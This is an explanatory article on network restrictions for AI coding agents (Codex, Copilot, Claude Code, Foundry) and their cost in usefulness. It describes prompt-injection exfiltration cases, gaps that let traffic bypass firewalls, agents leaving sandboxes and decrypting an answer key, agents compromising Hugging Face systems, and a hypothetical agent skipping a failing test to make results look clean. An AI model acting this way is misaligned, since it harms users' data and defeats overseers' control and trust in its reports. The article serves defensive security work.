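# Network restrictions on AI coding and research agents, and what they cost in usefulness

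## What network restrictions do and why agents are put under them

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results, so it can turn a written request into working code. A research agent is built the same way, but it searches for sources, reads them, queries databases and runs code to analyse what it finds. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It usually runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses those commands can reach. Network restrictions are rules about egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox for other computers.

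Developers restrict agents' network access for security, but an agent that cannot reach a package or a web page may fail at its task or spend time and money on a workaround. People who study misalignment, a model's pursuit of ends or means that its developers and users did not intend, are also interested in what an agent does when a connection is refused, because the refusal leaves a record.

### What agents use the network for

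The harness needs the network to reach the company that serves the model, unless the model runs on the same machine. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, 2026), an engineer's account of building such a system, lists fetching documentation, cloning public code repositories and searching for information as other reasons for network access.

Agents probably need network access most routinely to install packages. Most programs depend on libraries written by other people, which programmers download from a package registry, a public collection such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Users can't easily predict which libraries an agent will need. For that reason, one user in the forum thread *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting* had set Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to allow unrestricted internet access.

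In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) examined the reference solutions to the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and found that 36 required at least one outside domain. The solutions used 30 domains in all, for such things as the weights of a published language model or entries in a protein database. Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent for scientists, also connects to package hosts and research databases when it runs code. Agents need to send things out too. One task in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) requires a receipt for an uploaded report, and neither of the two runs with a blocked upload could finish it.

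### The two dangers

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They plant text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. The usual aim is exfiltration, which means sending private data to a destination that should not have it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. An attacker wrote the report and included instructions to run a short script that supposedly reproduces the bug. Codex runs the script, which sends the latest commit message from the user's repository to the attacker's server.

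Developers train models to resist malicious instructions, with considerable success. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's replies. The same article describes an exercise in which training barely helped. A researcher persuaded a colleague to paste an ordinary-looking prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's routine setup steps included a request to send the machine's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had supplied the instruction, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such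 a case. A rule that blocks the outgoing connection works even if the attack goes undetected.

Even without an attacker, a model may take a harmful action nobody asked for, often to complete its assigned task. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a job and, on another occasion, work out which benchmark they were taking and decrypt its answer key. The company does not expect this risk simply to shrink as models improve, because better models misread situations less but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. With a network connection, such behaviour can affect other people's computers, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the model-sharing company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a reason to treat agents under test as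 adversaries.

### From no network to open access

The strictest setting is no network at all. Many agents run in a container, a lightweight isolated environment, which an operator can start without a network connection. Name lookups and direct connections to other machines then fail, as Anthropic explains in its guide to secure deployment. Everything the task needs must be in place beforehand. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, for example, install a list of packages and run setup commands before the agent starts. The model also needs its own path to the sandbox. Docker's *Policies*, the manual page for its agent sandboxes, describes a "Locked Down" setting that blocks even the model provider until the user permits it.

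One step looser is a mirror, a copy of a package registry or of web pages that the operator keeps and offers in place of the live source. Companies also run package mirrors for reasons unrelated to AI, and PyPI's *Introduction* to its programming interfaces recommends one to any organisation that downloads heavily. When an administrator gives Claude Science a mirror, the software removes the public package hosts from the permitted addresses and adds the mirror's. According to Anthropic, a faulty mirror therefore produces an error instead of silently sending requests to the public source.

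An allowlist is a list of the domains an agent may reach. It is used with default deny, a rule that blocks every connection the list does not cover. A proxy, a program outside the agent's control, usually enforces both by receiving each of the agent's network requests and either forwarding or refusing it. Allowlists vary in length. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes accept up to 100 exact host names, and a site that redirects visitors needs another entry for the destination. Davidovich and colleagues used 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code.

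Allowing a whole domain can give an agent access to more than it needs. Docker warns that allowing github.com also allows whatever its users have put there, and E2B, which rents out sandboxes, notes that allowing one domain on shared hosting can open other destinations at the same address. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in one file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The allowlist didn't prevent this because it had to include Anthropic's own address. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it opens every function of the service to attackers as well as to the user.

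Some systems therefore also check the type of request. Each HTTP request has a method. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS are for requesting information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE are for sending or changing it. OpenAI lets Codex users permit only the first group. Adding this rule to a domain allowlist restricts the agent further. With all domains open, the rule is looser than an allowlist because the agent can read from anywhere, and it is an imperfect guard against exfiltration because the address in a GET request can contain data. Most web traffic is also encrypted, and Anthropic notes that an ordinary proxy cannot inspect what is inside the encrypted tunnel. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic before it can apply a rule about methods.

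A still looser restriction lets the user approve domains as they come up. In Claude Code's sandbox, for instance, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and Anthropic's software asks for approval when a command first needs a new one. The protection is about as good as the user's attention, which fades over time. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests of all kinds.

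In the least restrictive setup, the agent may connect to anything and the operator keeps a log. Docker's log lists each host, whether the rule allowed or blocked it, and how many times the sandbox tried to reach it. A log can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't block any connections, and data exfiltration through a legitimate service may appear in it as an ordinary successful request.

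### One package installation, step by step

Suppose an agent is repairing a program that needs Beautiful Soup, a Python library for extracting text from web pages. The agent tries to install it with pip, Python's standard installer, by running `pip install beautifulsoup4`. Network traffic can leave the sandbox only through a default-deny proxy, and pip reads the proxy's address from its settings.

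1. Ordinarily a program would begin by looking up the numerical address of pypi.org in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Here pip leaves the lookup to the proxy and asks it to open a tunnel to pypi.org.
2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If the name is there, the proxy looks up the address itself and connects.
3. Through the tunnel, pip requests the index page for beautifulsoup4. PyPA's *Legacy API*, documentation from the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, reproduces this exchange for the same library. The page comes from pypi.org, but the link on it leads to a second domain, files.pythonhosted.org, where the file is.
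4. Pip chooses a version and asks the proxy for another tunnel, this time to files.pythonhosted.org. The proxy checks the new name as it checked the first.
5. Pip downloads the file, compares it with the checksum in the link and installs it. If the library depends on others, pip fetches those in the same way.

The proxy should do the lookup in step 2, for two reasons given by simedw. Lookups are themselves messages to the outside and can carry data. And if the sandbox did its own lookups, a permitted name might resolve to a forbidden address, such as an internal machine that holds credentials. E2B's sandboxes, by contrast, keep access to a public DNS server by default when a customer filters by domain, though the customer can block it.

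Suppose the operator has listed pypi.org but forgotten files.pythonhosted.org. The first three steps succeed, so pip gets the list of versions and picks one, but the proxy refuses its request in step 4. Pip retries a few times, then gives up with an error that includes "Tunnel connection failed: 403", the wording Anthropic's troubleshooting notes give for a proxy's refusal in pip's output. If the operator has listed only files.pythonhosted.org, pip never gets the index. It prints some warnings about the connection, then reports that it could not find any version of the package, which a hasty reader could take to mean that the package doesn't exist.

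It is easy to leave a domain off an allowlist by mistake. Docker's manual explains that a pattern such as `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not example.com itself, yet its example for package managers lists only `*.pypi.org` and files.pythonhosted.org, which leaves out pypi.org. Users of Docker's middle setting would not notice, because that setting's built-in list already covers package managers.

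Systems differ in how clearly they show an agent what has happened to a blocked request. Davidovich and colleagues deliberately gave their agents only a bare 403, the web's general code for "forbidden", for an unlisted domain, and a refused connection for any attempt to go around the proxy. An ordinary website may also return a 403 for unrelated reasons, so an agent that has seen only that code may not know that a policy blocked it. Claude Code names the denied host in the command's result, according to Anthropic. In E2B's sandboxes, a blocked connection can even look open from the inside, although no data reaches the other end. These differences matter when judging what the agent does next. It may stop and report the problem, or it may look for a workaround, another route to the same goal, which can be as innocent as getting the same library from a permitted source.

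### Why the rule must bind every process

In the example, the agent only typed a command, and pip opened the connections. Commands start programs that can start other programs, and a package's installation script can open connections too. A restriction built into the agent's web-reading tool would not affect any of these connections.

The operating system or the network must also block any connection that does not go to the proxy, because programs don't always use the proxy they are given. Programs usually get its address from environment variables, which are settings that each program inherits from the one that started it. Pip, git and most download tools use these variables, but a program can ignore them. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, whose built-in function for web requests ignores the variables by default and connects directly. Hostile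 code can do the same on purpose. simedw's firewall allows connections only to the proxy's address and port, and the variables remain only as a convenience. Davidovich and colleagues applied their firewall rule to the user account that ran the agent, so that every child process inherited it, and before each run they tested the restriction by trying to bypass it.

Claude Code's sandbox also blocks some connections to hosts on its allowlist, because plain ssh, a tool for logging in to remote machines, and most database programs do not use the proxy variables. The sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in tools for fetching and searching the web, which follow separate permission rules. For anyone who wants a single boundary, Anthropic suggests running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

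### How to measure what a restriction costs

The plainest measure of usefulness is task success: the percentage of attempts that pass an automatic test of the result. Next is spending, either in money or in tokens, the fragments of text by which model providers charge. Davidovich and colleagues compare each agent with itself, with and without restrictions, where SR is the success rate and C the mean cost per task:

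- change in success = SR(restricted) − SR(open), in percentage points
- change in cost = 100 × (C(restricted) − C(open)) / C(open), in percent

Cost increases are expressed as percentages because some agents cost many times more than others even without restrictions. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent solves 80% of its tasks at $0.50 per task on an open network, and 70% at $0.75 under restrictions. Its success rate falls by 10 percentage points and its cost per task rises by 50%. Its cost per solved task rises by 71%, from about $0.63 to $1.07, because failed tasks cost money too.

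Time is hard to separate from success because each Terminal-Bench task has a time limit, and a workaround that takes too long counts as a failure. Averages over all runs can also mislead, since an agent that gives up at once takes little time and uses few tokens. Davidovich and colleagues therefore also compare time and tokens between passing runs of the same agent on the same task.

A restriction can improve on unrestricted access by only one measure, how often the agent interrupts the user. If the sandbox already limits the damage a command can do, there is less need to ask the user before running it. After Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Benchmarks do not usually measure this gain. The agents in the Terminal-Bench experiment, for example, ran with no user to interrupt.

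## OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot: cloud agents with limited internet access by default

OpenAI's Codex in the cloud and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly the Copilot coding agent, also work mostly unattended. The user assigns a task, the agent works on it in an environment the company hosts, and the user returns later to a set of proposed changes. A task could wait for hours if the agent stopped to ask about each new domain, so both companies have customers set the network rules beforehand, and both restrict access until a customer loosens those rules. By default, OpenAI's agent has no network access while it works, while GitHub's can download packages from sources on an allowlist.

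### Codex: online setup, offline work

A Codex cloud task has two phases. In the setup phase, a script installs the project's packages and tools with full internet access. In the agent phase that follows, Codex reads the code, edits it and runs commands, which by default cannot reach the internet. Customers can store secrets, such as the password to a private package registry. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent phase.

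Because setup finishes before the agent starts, the internet connection is off and the stored secrets are gone by the time Codex reads untrusted text, such as a bug report that an attacker may have written. This order protects much less against a malicious package. Installation scripts run during setup, so a hostile script would have access to both the secrets and an open connection.

It also means someone has to work out in advance what the task will need. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, one user wrote that none of their JavaScript or TypeScript projects had worked in Codex so far. Another explained that the setup script had to install everything because the container had no connection afterwards. A third got an installation to work by skipping the scripts that some packages run after they are installed, and called the result "not ideal".

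At the time, users could not turn on network access for the agent phase. OpenAI added that option on 3 June 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the feature was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*).

### What each Codex setting stops

Customers set internet access separately for each environment, the saved configuration in which Codex works on a project. "Off" blocks the internet for the whole agent phase. "On" requires a choice among three starting lists. "None" is an empty allowlist, "Common dependencies" is a ready-made one, and "All" permits every domain. Customers can add their own domains to the first two. They can also limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

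OpenAI's example of a prompt injection shows how the settings differ. In the example, a planted script sends a commit message to httpbin.org in a POST request.

| Setting for the agent phase | What happens to the planted script | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Off | It fails | Nothing until the next setup phase |
| None, plus the customer's own domains | It fails unless the customer has listed httpbin.org | Whatever the listed services allow |
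| Common dependencies | It fails, because httpbin.org is not on the list | Uploads to any listed domain that accepts them |
| All, with GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | It fails, because it uses POST | Reading from any site, and sending data inside a web address |
| All, with every method | It succeeds | Any web request |

The Common dependencies list had 71 domains when Willison described it in June 2025, and OpenAI was still publishing a list of that length in the spring of 2026. Most are package registries, Linux distributions and programming language home pages. Some, such as github.com, gitlab.com, google.com and azure.com, are much broader services that attackers can also use. *configuring codex securely across every platform and use case*, a guide from the security company PromptArmor, warns that the preset list leaves several exfiltration routes open and that attacks researchers have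 demonstrated against it still work.

Limiting the methods blocks the more obvious of these routes, but it can also block harmless work. Git sends a POST request when it fetches code over an ordinary web connection, so if a customer allows github.com but only the three reading methods, Codex may be able to view a repository's pages but not clone it.

Besides exfiltration and prompt injection, OpenAI warns that Codex may bring malware or vulnerable code into a project, or include material whose licence forbids that use. An allowlist reduces the number of sources, but public registries sometimes carry malicious packages, and the limit on methods has no effect because downloads use GET requests. OpenAI relies mostly on users to manage these risks, telling them to permit only the domains and methods they need and always to review Codex's output and work log. It concedes that finding the right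 domains "might take some trial and error".

Even the "All" option allows only web traffic. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex Cloud Environments* that everything leaving a Codex container passes through an HTTP and HTTPS proxy. In the thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests failed with a network-unreachable error when they called Alpaca, a stock-trading service. The reply was that Node.js web requests must be explicitly configured to use the proxy. Another user got the same error with internet access switched on, Common dependencies selected, api.openai.com added and all methods allowed. Changing the allowlist would not help a program that tries to connect directly instead of through the proxy.

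### The new Codex Cloud of September 2026

The settings above come from documentation that OpenAI published before it rebuilt the product. On 30 September 2026, VeitB announced reusable environments on OpenAI's developer forum in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026). A customer now sets up an environment once, with its code, packages and settings, and each new task starts from that saved state. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a third-party guide to the new documentation, describes two restricted choices, a "Package managers" preset and "Custom domains only", which appear to work roughly like Common dependencies and None. Administrators can restrict access further for a whole workspace.

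The handling of secrets has changed more. According to CodeReport Global, a customer can store a credential as a "network secret", and programs in the environment receive only a placeholder. When a program sends the placeholder to an approved destination over HTTPS, the proxy replaces it with the real credential. Codex can therefore use a service that requires a credential during the agent phase without holding one it could leak. It can still do anything the credential allows, so a credential with broad permissions remains dangerous. Secrets stored in ordinary environment variables lack this protection because programs receive them directly.

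Environments can also join a company's private network through Tailscale, a service that links machines as if they were on the same local network. Tailscale, which learned of the integration only when OpenAI released it, warned on 6 October that Codex could by default reach nearly everything on such a network. It advised customers to label Codex's machines and write rules for what they may contact. Only web traffic is allowed, plus other TCP traffic (the kind most programs use) if it goes through the proxy. Access to the private network is useful for testing code against internal services, but it also exposes more data to an agent that reads untrusted text. The public allowlist then matters more because there is more data to steal.

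### Copilot's firewall

Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as testing. It delivers its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people review before the project accepts them. By default, a firewall limits the agent's internet access. GitHub says this is to guard against data exfiltration, whether caused by malicious instructions or by unexpected behaviour from Copilot.

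The firewall always permits the hosts through which Copilot communicates with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds these:

- package repositories for common operating systems, such as Debian and Ubuntu
- container registries, which store ready-made software environments
- package registries for twelve programming languages
- certificate authorities, which programs consult when they check that an encrypted site is genuine
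- the hosts from which Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, downloads its browsers

By default, Copilot can install a library it discovers it needs halfway through a task, while Codex can't. The drawback is that Copilot is always connected to services that many other people also use.

A customer can switch off the recommended list, leaving Copilot able to reach only GitHub's own hosts and any custom entries. A custom entry can be a domain, which includes its subdomains, or a full web address, which covers only that path and anything under it. For example, an entry for `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` lets Copilot read that project's packages but not those of project-2 on the same host. Codex's older settings worked only with whole domains. A customer can also disable the firewall, which lets Copilot connect to any host, but GitHub warns that this raises the risk of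 leaks.

GitHub has gradually made these controls easier to find and added some of them at the organisation level. In May 2025 users added domains through a configuration variable, and the Japanese developer's post *GitHub Copilot Coding AgentのFirewall設定* (2025) says it was very hard to tell where to put it. That July, GitHub added a settings page to each repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April 2026 that administrators can set the firewall and the allowlist for all of an organisation's repositories at once, and can stop individual repositories from adding entries. Otherwise, these settings are still controlled in each repository. By August the same page also had separate firewall settings for Copilot's code reviews.

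### What the firewall does not cover

GitHub documents three gaps in the firewall. It applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover setup steps, so these can download anything, much as in Codex. It also does not cover MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. If a team installs an MCP server that fetches web pages, Copilot may be able to read a site through that server even though the firewall would block a shell command from reaching it. An administrator who wants to reliably limit the agent's access therefore has to check what each server can reach.

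The firewall also works only inside the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub acknowledges a third limit, that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall, and says customers should not treat it as a "comprehensive security solution". GitHub's documentation from April 2026 already listed all three.

The firewall's limit to GitHub Actions may soon matter more. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would merge the cloud agent with Copilot's chat on its website and mobile app no earlier than 28 September. The agent would then run on a faster system called Sandbox. The merged product is on by default. GitHub did not say whether the firewall and its custom entries would carry over, so an organisation that depends on them would be wise to test whether a forbidden address is still blocked after the move.

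Neither company's cloud settings apply to an agent running on a developer's own computer. GitHub made local sandboxes for Copilot generally available on 7 October, with network rules that an organisation can impose and its developers cannot weaken (GitHub, 2026). *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's separate controls for local use of Codex.

### The warning on the pull request

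When the firewall blocks a connection from Copilot, GitHub puts a warning in the description of a new pull request or in a comment on an existing one. The warning lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The version reproduced in the Japanese post is written in the first person, as if by Copilot.

The pull request's reviewer is the person most likely to act on the warning, although GitHub does not assign the job to anyone. The reviewer has to decide whether the code is untested or incomplete because something was missing, and whether Copilot had a good reason to make the request. The command shown in the warning helps with both questions. If Copilot had run the planted script from OpenAI's example, the warning would have shown httpbin.org next to a command that uploads the latest commit, and a careful reviewer would have spotted the attack. An address next to the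 project's usual test command is probably harmless. It is harder to judge how much such records reveal about a model's intentions, and Alibaba's training runs illustrate that problem better.

A reviewer often can't fix the cause, because only a repository administrator can add an address. If the organisation has forbidden custom entries, only an organisation owner can. In a large company, the warning may have to pass through two or three people before Copilot can try again. Codex users have to look for the refused connection in the work log, which OpenAI asks them to review.

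### One failing test in both products

A hypothetical Python library reads measurements of river levels. One of its tests downloads a sample file from `https://data.rivers.example/samples/`, a host that neither company lists. A user asks the agent to fix a bug in how the library reads dates.

With Codex's default settings:

1. The setup script installs the library's packages. The network is on, but the script does not run the tests, so nothing fetches the sample file.
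2. The agent phase begins and the network goes off. Codex finds the bug, changes the code and runs the tests.
3. The test that needs the file fails with a network error. Codex now can't tell whether its change works on real measurements.
4. Codex might say so in its final message, or write a small sample file by hand and test against that. It might also mark the test as one to skip, which would make the results look clean while leaving the change unchecked.

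The safer fix is to download the file in the setup script and have the test read the saved copy, which leaves the agent phase offline. Alternatively, the user can turn on internet access, choose Common dependencies and add data.rivers.example. The user can also apply the limit on methods without blocking the download, which is a GET request. If the site redirects downloads to another domain, the user must add that domain too.

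Copilot would fail at the same test, because the recommended allowlist covers packages but not a project's own data. This time, the pull request would include a warning with the blocked address and the test command. The reviewer would see that an ordinary test made the request and ask an administrator to allow it. The administrator could allow only the samples folder's address rather than the whole host, or move the download into Copilot's setup steps, where the firewall doesn't apply. Someone would then have to ask Copilot to run the tests again.

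In both products, the first attempt produces a change that nobody has fully tested, and the user has to run a second. Downloading the file during setup avoids loosening the network restriction, but it works only because the file is known in advance and does not change. A test that places an order with a live service, as a test of trading software might, cannot use a saved file. Developers must either allow the connection or write a simulated service for the agent to test against.

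### Observing traffic before blocking it

Users of Codex and Copilot usually discover a missing domain when a task fails. Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, where companies run their own agents, offers another way to build the list of allowed domains. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) introduced the feature in September 2026 as a preview that Microsoft does not intend for production use. The operator attaches an egress policy to the agent, with named rules in a fixed order and a default action for everything else. In Audit mode the operator observes the agent's calls without blocking them, and in Enforced mode Foundry blocks whatever the rules do not allow.

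Imam's example is an agent that checks invoices and needs only two outside services, one for payment records and one for vendor information. The policy allows only those two host names, and the operator starts it in Audit mode. If a document contains an unfamiliar upload link, or a new library contacts an unexpected address, the operator can see the call and decide what to do. After switching to Enforced, the operator should test one call that should succeed and one that should fail, because the agent can work even if the restriction doesn't. As with Copilot, the platform's own connections stay open under a default deny.

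The sample configuration has two settings called "mode". The one for the wider safety policy is set to "Blocking", and the one for egress is set to "Audit". Someone who noticed only the first could wrongly believe that Foundry was already blocking unapproved connections.

For the river library, a trial run in a mode like Audit would have put data.rivers.example on the operator's list before any task failed. GitHub's warnings can't do this because they cover only blocked requests, and a run with the firewall disabled would produce none. But Audit mode provides no protection while it is on, which is presumably why Imam tells readers to use a test project and hosts they control. It also shows the operator only the addresses that the agent contacted during the trial. A different bug may require a different library, and once Foundry starts refusing connections, the agent may try addresses that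 it had no reason to contact when everything worked.

### What is known about the cost

OpenAI and GitHub do not say in their documentation of these controls how many customers loosen the defaults, how often the restrictions block a request, or how many tasks fail as a result. Both could probably count at least the blocked requests, and GitHub already generates a warning for them.

User complaints show what can go wrong but not how often, and some concern faults or misunderstandings instead of the policy itself. In *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, a user reports that every attempt to reach a custom domain returned a 403 error despite the unrestricted setting, and concludes that OpenAI was applying a hidden list. But the user had tried to grant access through an environment variable, while OpenAI's documentation describes a setting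 on the environment, so the restriction may never have been lifted. Users who can't tell a policy from a fault may spend hours on the wrong repair or remove the restriction altogether. The Terminal-Bench experiment by Davidovich and colleagues gives a better idea of how much an allowlist reduces agents' success.

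## Claude Code: permitted domains, and a question to the user about new ones

The web version of Claude Code, whose allowlist Davidovich and colleagues adapted, works much like the cloud versions of Codex and Copilot. Claude Code also runs on a developer's own computer, where it can ask whether to allow an unfamiliar domain because the developer is usually at the keyboard.

### How the local sandbox works

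The local sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Claude Code starts shell commands inside a boundary that the operating system enforces. Anthropic uses different tools for this on each system:

- On a Mac, Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework by default blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy.
- On Linux, a program called bubblewrap puts the command in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the user's network. Another program, socat, relays traffic to the proxy.
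- On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

Every program that a command starts inherits the boundary, whatever the model intended and whatever the command's name suggests.

The proxy runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and applies the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. It refuses to connect to an allowed domain that resolves only to the user's own machine, but it does connect to allowed domains on a company's internal network.

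The sandbox also restricts files. By default, commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords and keys. Users can block access to those files or have the proxy replace a placeholder with the real credential, as in the new Codex Cloud. Otherwise, the network rule is the main thing that stops a hostile command from sending the passwords and keys to an outside server. The network rule depends on the limits on writing, because a command that could edit a startup file or Claude Code's settings might give itself more access the next time.

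### What happens at an unlisted domain

Suppose Claude is fixing the river library from the earlier example and runs the test that downloads a file from data.rivers.example. The command waits while Claude Code asks the user whether to allow the connection. "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in future sessions too. After either answer, the download continues and the test can finish in the same run. With Codex or Copilot, someone would have to change a setting and start another run.

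When a user approves a new domain for a command and saves the answer, Claude Code stores it as a rule for its built-in tool for fetching web pages, so that tool can also read the site without asking.

An organisation can use its managed settings to stop Claude Code from asking users about new domains. The proxy then refuses every domain that isn't on the organisation's list, even if a developer has added it to their own settings, so a developer who needs another domain has to ask an administrator. Individual users can choose a similarly strict setting that still allows the domains they have approved themselves.

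Without one of these strict settings, whether Claude Code asks about a new domain depends on the user's permission mode, which controls how much Claude may do without approval. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach unlisted domains without asking the user, so turning on the sandbox does not by itself limit commands to an allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode.

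Since August 2026, Anthropic has also been making "auto mode" the default, and *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions in current versions. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Claude submits each command with a list of the extra hosts it needs, and the classifier judges the command and the hosts together. Its approval lasts only as long as that command runs. If Claude lists pypi.org for a package installation but omits files.pythonhosted.org, the proxy refuses the connection to the omitted host and names that host in the result. Claude then adds the host and runs the command again, so a refused connection can be a routine step in getting permission.

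### How a restriction could make the agent more useful

At its release, Claude Code asked for approval before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argued that fixed boundaries could improve both security and the agent's ability to work alone, because commands within those boundaries no longer need approval. The agent waits less, and the user decides only about exceptions.

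Users get this benefit only in the sandbox's auto-allow mode. A second mode applies the same restrictions but keeps the usual approval prompts.

Anthropic's evidence for the benefit is the 84% fall in permission prompts. The figure comes from the company's internal use of Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *権限プロンプトの先へ* (2025), a Japanese translation of the launch post. Taken at face value, it means a user who used to see 100 prompts would see 16. Anthropic repeated the figure in May 2026 without saying how many people or sessions it covered, or whether the work was comparable before and after.

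The number of prompts could fall even as the agent finishes less work, because a program that can't use the proxy may fail without the user seeing a question about the network. The figure also combines the effects of the file and network restrictions. Many of the prompts that disappeared may have been for commands, such as local tests, that never needed the internet. The network restriction still contributed, because running such commands without asking would be much riskier if they could send files anywhere.

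Anthropic has published one figure that comes closer to measuring output. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But this figure is for auto mode, not the sandbox, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox less favorably than the launch post did, calling sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users must configure each new capability and tasks that need the network break the isolation.

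### Do users read the questions?

Asking the user protects them only if they think about the answer. Within weeks of releasing Claude Code, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. By August 2026 it put the approval rate at 97%, up from roughly 93% in an earlier report. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented and only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they examined the plans more closely, though they may just have had more opinions about plans.

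Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual about the consequences. Even so, the early figure suggests that fewer prompts would not solve the problem, because testers still approved about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

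The experiment used commands, not domains. A question about a domain is shorter, and many developers will recognise pypi.org, but the user cannot tell from a site's name what a program is about to send there.

Hasty answers can also have lasting effects. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 AI agent users, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. In Claude Code, the equivalent answer leaves the domain open in later sessions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent is trusted to do. Some users turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports it examined, and explains that these users accept the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

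Anthropic first answered this objection with the sandbox, which prompts the user less often, and then with the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate did not decline in longer sessions. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review of important infrastructure. It is probably better than a distracted user, but an organisation that can predict which domains its developers need gets firmer protection from a managed list, which does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time.

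### When the sandbox does not apply

If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing on a Linux machine or the user is on Windows without WSL2, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Commands that would have run automatically in the sandbox then go through the usual approval process. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a warning to the user, but someone who misses it could still believe that the network restriction is in force. An organisation can require Claude Code to exit when the sandbox cannot start, but developers whose machines can't run the sandbox then can't use Claude Code.

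Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, an option Anthropic provides for tools that don't work inside it. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed" unless an earlier rule already allows the command. In June 2026, 43% of active users of the terminal version had such rules for programs such as Python or Node.js, which can run any code Claude writes. For these users, a Python script that the sandbox has just blocked might run again with full network access and without a prompt. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, and users or administrators can turn off the retry option.

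Docker does not work in the sandbox, and on a Mac neither does Git over SSH, even to an allowed host. A user can exempt such programs, but they then run with the user's full access to files and the network. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* adds that MCP servers and hooks, which are commands Claude Code runs automatically at set points, also run outside the sandbox. For this reason, Anthropic does not consider the local sandbox enough for fully unattended work.

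### Claude Code on the web

The web version runs each session in a virtual machine that Anthropic hosts. Simon Willison, who tried it before release, compared it to running Claude Code with permission checks turned off inside Anthropic's container, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (2025) reported. Protection therefore depends heavily on the environment. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels of network access:

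- None blocks outbound connections from the session's network.
- Trusted, the default, permits a ready-made allowlist.
- Custom permits the customer's own list, with or without the ready-made one.
- Full permits every domain.

"None" is stricter than Codex's "Off" during setup. Codex has internet access then, but Claude Code applies the chosen level to the setup script too, so package installations fail under "None". If the script ends with an error, the session doesn't start.

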